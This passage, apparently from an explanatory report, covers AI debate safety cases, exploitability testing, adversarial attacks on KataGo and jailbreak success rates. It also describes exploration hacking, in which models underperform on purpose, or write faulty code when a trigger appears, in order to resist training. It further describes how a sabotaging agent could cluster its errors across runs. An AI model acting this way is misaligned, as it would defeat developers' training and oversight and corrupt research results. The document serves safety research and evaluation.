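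In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar problem with models that compete for an audience. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the more popular message and, in one version of the training, to predict what the audience thought of both.

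The table gives the results for that version. Win rates are against the untrained model, and the other columns show how often GPT-4o flagged messages for each kind of harm before and after training.

| Task and harm | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's flagged messages | Llama's win rate | Llama's flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
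| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. For example, the 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but in its tables the two numbers come from different training methods.

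Training made Llama more persuasive to real people as well as to simulated audiences. In a human test, people preferred the trained model's sales pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

This kind of competition differs from debate because the audience sees only the two messages and neither writer can answer the other. In one of El and Zou's examples, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a debate, a rival could win by pointing this out to a judge who had the description. A rival that cannot reply gains nothing by noticing the invented detail and may do better by inventing one too. Researchers could test whether debate can reverse the effect by showing the audience the product description and letting each seller challenge the other's pitch.

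## Measuring how far a trained pair is from equilibrium, and what can then be claimed

Two players that stop gaining on each other, as Alice and Bob largely did in Google DeepMind's debate experiment, may be near equilibrium, or each may have weaknesses the other never found. To tell which, a tester has to freeze one of them and train a new opponent against it.

### Training a fresh opponent

The test has five steps:

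1. Freeze one player so that its strategy no longer changes.
2. Train a new opponent to beat it under the same rules.
3. When the opponent stops improving or the budget runs out, measure its average payoff in new games.
4. Subtract what the opponent's side would get at equilibrium. The difference is the exploitability that the test has found.
5. Repeat the test with the other player frozen.

Suppose the frozen player is the checker who inspects part A half the time, whose exploitability is 0.25. By the end of its training, a new hider puts the error in B 90% of the time. The checker then earns 0.6 on average, which is 0.15 below the game's value of 0.75, so the test has found 0.15 of the 0.25 exploitability.

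Testing both players gives a lower bound on the sum of their exploitabilities without requiring the game's value. Suppose the frozen hider splits evenly between A and B, and a new checker learns to inspect A 80% of the time, which earns 1.3. The gap between 1.3 and 0.6 is 0.7, so the two exploitabilities must add up to at least 0.7, and their true sum is 1.

A new opponent can never gain more than a best response would, so any gain it makes is a lower bound on exploitability. If it gains nothing, the frozen player may be near equilibrium, but the opponent's training may also have been too short or badly tuned. A tester can check the training procedure by planting a weakness. For example, they could train a copy of a debater to concede whenever its opponent cites a certain journal, then see whether a new opponent trained against the copy discovers this. If it does not, the same procedure's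 failure to find a weakness in the original debater is only weak evidence that the debater is near equilibrium.

Fixed test sets are a weaker check, because nobody adapts them to the model under test. The disguised prompts in HarmBench, for instance, come from attacks on other models. When Paulus and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on an AdvGame defender, PAIR succeeded 9.1% of the time and TAP, a similar method, 12.8%. GCG, which searches for strings that need not be readable, succeeded 24.4% of the time. The attacker from the defender's own training succeeded 9.7% of the time, so a tester who relied on it alone would have measured less than half of GCG's success rate.

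Training a new opponent can take a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less. It needs no training and searches for varied situations in which a policy makes mistakes. It can find weaknesses early, but like a trained opponent, it cannot show that none remain.

### A Go program that loses to weak players

KataGo is an open-source program that learned the board game Go through self-play and plays it far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found weaknesses in KataGo by training an adversary against a frozen copy. Professionals and amateurs had used the program since 2019 without anyone reporting these weaknesses. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. An untrained adversary would lose nearly every game to KataGo,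 which makes learning hard, so the team started with early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

Their first adversary beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo did not search ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. After the team added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. But when they trained an adversary against the patched program, it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until late in the game, often until one move before the capture.

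KataGo normally searches ahead, and researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines for each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, yet this "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

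If the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is a 50% win rate. The adversary's 97.3% win rate therefore means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 points out of a possible 50. Yet the adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and beat a KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

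So a player can be extremely strong and still far from minimax play. KataGo's results against professionals show how well it answers sensible moves. A minimax strategy must also answer strange moves well, and those rarely come up in self-play. This gap exists even though Go does not require randomisation, since both players can see the whole board.

### Defences that stop only the old attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

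Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from this programme and two other defences. One was nine rounds of alternating training, in which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo learned to resist it. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's weakness came from its network design. The table shows how often each defended program lost to adversaries trained against it.

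| Defended program | Type of attack | Program's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift", a new trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a new adversary | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
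| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The result after nine rounds shows that testing a policy only against old opponents can be misleading. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the nine adversaries it had trained against. The new adversary in the table used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program.

The defences did make attacks harder. That adversary's win rate fell to 4% when the program had 4,096 visits. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research group FAR.AI, the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. But in the alternating training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, which limited how many kinds of attack the program could learn from.

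Since the vision transformer has the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. They suggest trying PSRO or the method behind DeepNash, which might find such attacks during training. But PSRO did badly in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison, so it would need testing in Go before anyone relied on it.

On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers still describe the defences as helpful but incomplete. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of KataGo's networks from 2025 or 2026. In July 2026, the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, but 观察者网 reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that he had a two-stone handicap. He started the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. The value of the game with that handicap strongly favours him, so the match is weak evidence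 of how exploitable KataGo is.

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by how much computing power it takes to train a winning adversary. A developer can then defend a claim such as "six new opponents, each trained with 10% of the defender's compute, gained at most two points". The claim is useful if the likely attackers have less computing power than the testers. It is less reassuring if the player under test is a very capable model that might find weaknesses in its opponent or judge that the testers missed.

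### Certificates for games seen only through a simulator

A proof that a pair is near equilibrium needs an upper bound on exploitability. In a small game, a program can get this bound by computing the best response over the whole tree of positions. Zhang and Sandholm found a way to get one from part of the tree when a tester can explore the game only by playing it in a simulator. The simulator has to list the moves available at each position and give correct limits on the payoffs still possible.

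1. Play a game and add the positions it reaches to a partial tree.
2. Estimate the probability of each chance event from how often it has happened, and add a margin of error.
3. Where the tree stops, use the simulator's limits. Assume the highest possible payoff when working out what a player might gain, and the lowest when working out what the player can guarantee.
4. Compute the best response to each player's strategy under these assumptions. The gap between the two results is an upper bound on the sum of the exploitabilities.

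After t games, all the estimates used in the bound are correct with probability at least 1 − 2/t². In tests, the method gave useful bounds after exploring a small fraction of the tree.

Suppose the hider can also put the error in a part C, which none of the sampled games have reached. If the simulator guarantees that the hider loses at least 1 point for an error in C, nobody needs to explore C, because the hider loses only 0.75 at equilibrium without it. If the simulator guarantees only that the loss is between 0 and 3, the certificate has to allow for a hider who always uses C and loses nothing, so the checker's certified guarantee is zero.

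A debate is closer to the second case. After almost any opening statement, either side might still win, so the limits are 0 and 1 nearly everywhere. Sampled debates also cover almost none of what the players could write. The certified gap would therefore stay near 1, which is uninformative. Certificates may still help with a simplified debate, such as one where players choose from a short list of arguments, but the result would not cover arguments outside the list.

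Zhang and Sandholm also prove that no method can make such bounds shrink at a rate faster than √(log t / t). They consider a player choosing between a sure payoff of ½ and a gamble worth slightly more or slightly less. The closer the two are in value, the more games it takes to tell which is better.

### How many games a small tolerance takes

The same limit affects a tester who only wants to measure the average payoff between two fixed players. If payoffs have a standard deviation of σ, the average over n games has a standard error of σ/√n. To get this down to a tolerance δ, the tester needs:

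**n = (σ/δ)²**

If game results have a standard deviation of 1, measuring their average to a tolerance of 0.01 takes 10,000 games. The prover–estimator example required play to be within about 0.00004 of equilibrium, which takes (1/0.00004)², or 625 million games. Even then, the measured average would be off by more than the tolerance about a third of the time. Reaching 95% confidence would take 2.4 billion games. If a human judge spent five minutes on each game, 625 million games would take 52 million hours.

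A tester can reduce the number of games needed by comparing the old and new opponents on the same questions with the same random draws. If their payoffs differ in only 1% of games, and then by 1 point, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.1, and the tester needs 6.25 million pairs of games instead of 625 million.

The designer can also choose a game that tolerates larger errors. In prover–estimator debate, cutting the rounds from three to two and using arguments with a stability of 2 instead of 4 raises the tolerance from 0.00004 to 0.00125. Confirming a payoff to within 0.00125 takes 640,000 games. It is worth calculating how many test games are needed before choosing the number of rounds.

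These figures account only for sampling error against one opponent. When the original Go adversary won none of 50 games, the tester could be 95% confident that its true win rate was below 6%. That bound was valid for that adversary, but further training produced one that won 47%. Once sampling error is small compared with the gains that new opponents make, extra money is better spent on training more opponents than on playing more games.

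### Four claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research with false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The case has four main claims.

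To claim that training reached an approximate equilibrium, a developer would need a proof that players of realistic size can play near equilibrium, evidence that training has stopped improving them, and a reason to think that training did not get stuck away from equilibrium. The theorem for prover–estimator debate supplies part of the proof, although its bound on the estimator's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims. Learning curves and games between saved copies can show that improvement has stopped. The third requirement has the least support. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that leader–follower equilibria are quick to compute in games small enough to write out as a table, but they acknowledge that debate is not such a game. KataGo shows why a player's strength and long training history cannot meet this requirement.

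**At equilibrium, the system gives mostly correct answers.** Since nobody can check the answers directly, the sketch compares them with the answers an imaginary process would give if it wrote out every argument and counterargument and asked a human about each endpoint. The developer has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and then argue that those answers are usually true.

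The corrected prover–estimator theorem provides such a proof for stable arguments, but nobody knows how many research questions have them. The imaginary process may also be wrong. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is promising, may not break down into steps that a judge can follow. A debater might also change the meaning of a word from one subclaim to the next, and prover–estimator debate has no rule against this.

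Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest requirements. Developers could compare judges' verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but the judges might make different mistakes elsewhere. If a model replaces the human judges during training, developers also need evidence that it imitates them accurately.

**Honesty persists in deployment.** A model may meet unfamiliar questions after training, or may have behaved well only because it was in training. In the sketch, training therefore continues during deployment. The developers use debates to evaluate every answer and action, and they update the model at regular intervals. A version of the model trained as a checker also debates the final paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

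Supporting this claim would require evidence that updates come often enough and reach every copy of the model. The debate experiments so far ended when training did, so they do not test it. Repeating the final check helps only if its errors are independent. If each check misses a false paper 20% of the time, all five of five independent checks miss it 0.03% of the time. If all the misses come from one blind spot in the judge, five checks still miss it 20% of the time.

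**The setting tolerates occasional errors.** Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if a few decisions can do only a little damage. The worst loss from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions between updates, must be small compared with everything at stake. If one bad action can waste at most an hour of a researcher's time and updates come every 100 actions, at most 100 hours can be lost between updates. An agent that can delete a company's only copy of its data is not in a low-stakes setting, however rarely it errs.

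For the research agent, developers would use threat modelling to estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage takes, then show that the error rate is too low to allow that many in one run. The average error rate is not enough for this calculation, because errors may be concentrated in some runs. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is about one in five million. But a model that made 30 errors in every third run and none in the others would have the same error rate and could succeed in a third of its runs.

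Resetting the datacentre does not prevent the model from clustering its errors in certain runs, because it could use some feature of the research question to decide when to misbehave, without remembering earlier runs. The developers therefore need a limit on errors within each run. They can look for clusters by counting the errors in each run on tasks with known answers, though a model that recognises such tasks could behave well on them.

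The sketch does not extend to high-stakes settings, where even one error may be unacceptable and retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, which would help but would not eliminate errors.

### When a model avoids what training would reward

Buhl and colleagues guess that exploration hacking is the main threat to their first claim. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an agent strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. It can work because training reinforces only the behaviour that the model produces.

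Suppose training samples eight answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. If a debater uses a certain strong objection in 10% of its answers, 57% of the groups of eight contain it, and training soon makes it common. If the debater uses it once in a million answers, only one group in 125,000 contains it, so a training run with 10,000 questions will probably never reward it.

Suppose Bob could expose a false claim of Alice's but never does. Alice's reward stays level, neither player changes and the payoffs still add to a constant. This looks the same as equilibrium, but Bob could gain by changing his strategy. The payoff gives him no reason to hold back, so he must have an aim outside the game, such as keeping the judge from learning something. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, they may share that aim.

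The exploitability test can fail for the same reason. A new opponent that starts from the same model may withhold the same objection, and the tester would then record no gain. At least one new opponent should therefore start from a different model, preferably one that the tester has more reason to trust.

Jang and colleagues showed that a language model can resist training in this way if researchers teach it to. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, to do badly on chosen tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore its performance. In one experiment, the model learned to write faulty code when a program imported a software package that safety testers commonly use. It passed about 65% of tests without this trigger and 20% with it. Reinforcement learning restored its performance if it had been trained to do this for only 40 steps, but not if it had been trained for 180.

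How a model underperformed also mattered. On multiple-choice biology questions, a model that tried to pick any wrong answer rose from 25% to over 50% correct under reinforcement learning. The accuracy of a model that picked the shortest answer stayed flat, although it followed its rule less reliably. The first model's choices varied, which probably gave training more chances to reward a correct answer. If a player's moves become less varied, the change is therefore worth investigating, even when the player's reward looks stable.

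Flat reward is only one possible sign. A model can also let its reward rise and then settle below its real ability, or earn high reward while avoiding the particular behaviour the developer wants. For example, a debater might win often with ordinary objections but never raise one type of flaw. Its reward curve would look healthy, so a tester would have to check which flaws it raises.

Jang and colleagues found that another language model, reading only the outputs, could tell their modified models apart from models that were simply less capable. Adding a little random noise to the weights sometimes improved the faulty code, which would be odd if the model lacked the skill. Supervised training on good examples restored performance within 10 steps on the biology questions and about 100 on the coding tasks. The researchers caution that their models reasoned openly about underperforming, so stealthier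 ones could be harder to catch. Good examples may also be unavailable for the questions that need debate.

Jang and colleagues also examined leading models that had not been trained to resist. Some reasoned explicitly about suppressing exploration when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when they found that information in their surroundings than when a prompt supplied it. The researchers conclude that these models are limited more by a weak tendency to act on such a plan than by an inability to form one. Exploration hacking is therefore a plausible risk, but the experiments do not show that it has distorted a real training run.

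The safety case needs an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward. One proposal is to sample many critiques from a trusted model and keep the best. If these win more often than Bob's, Bob is missing or withholding something. Another is to train Bob further while Alice is frozen and see whether her reward falls. Neither test would reveal a move that only the untrusted model can find. Buhl and colleagues expect that a strong guarantee will need methods for examining the model's internals. Their approach has the advantage that nobody has to define or detect scheming, as long as the reward is mostly right.

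### A checklist for reviewers

1. **Payoffs.** Do the logged payoffs add to the same constant in every game, including penalties for format and length? If not, ask what both players could gain together.
2. **Opponents.** How many new opponents did the testers train against each player, and did any start from a different model? Games against saved copies are not a substitute.
3. **Budget.** How much computing power did each opponent get, and was it still improving at the end? If it was, the result understates the exploitability that a slightly larger budget would find.
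4. **Planted weaknesses.** Did the same procedure find a flaw that the testers had put there on purpose?
5. **Permitted moves.** Could the opponents do everything that a user, an attacker or the model itself can do in deployment?
6. **Repairs.** Did the developers train the player again after the test? If so, they need new opponents, because the old ones mainly show that the old attack no longer works.
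7. **Tolerance.** How close to equilibrium does the safety theorem require the pair to be, and did the testers play enough games to measure a gap that small?
8. **Exploration.** What evidence is there that neither player avoids moves that would earn it more? A flat reward curve does not count.
9. **The judge.** How often is the judge wrong on questions with known answers, and do the trained players steer towards those errors?
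10. **Errors in deployment.** How many bad actions would cause serious harm, and what stops the model from concentrating its permitted errors in one run?
11. **Wording.** Does the developer claim that no opponent can exploit the system, or that the opponents in the test did not? Only a proof or a certificate can support the first claim.
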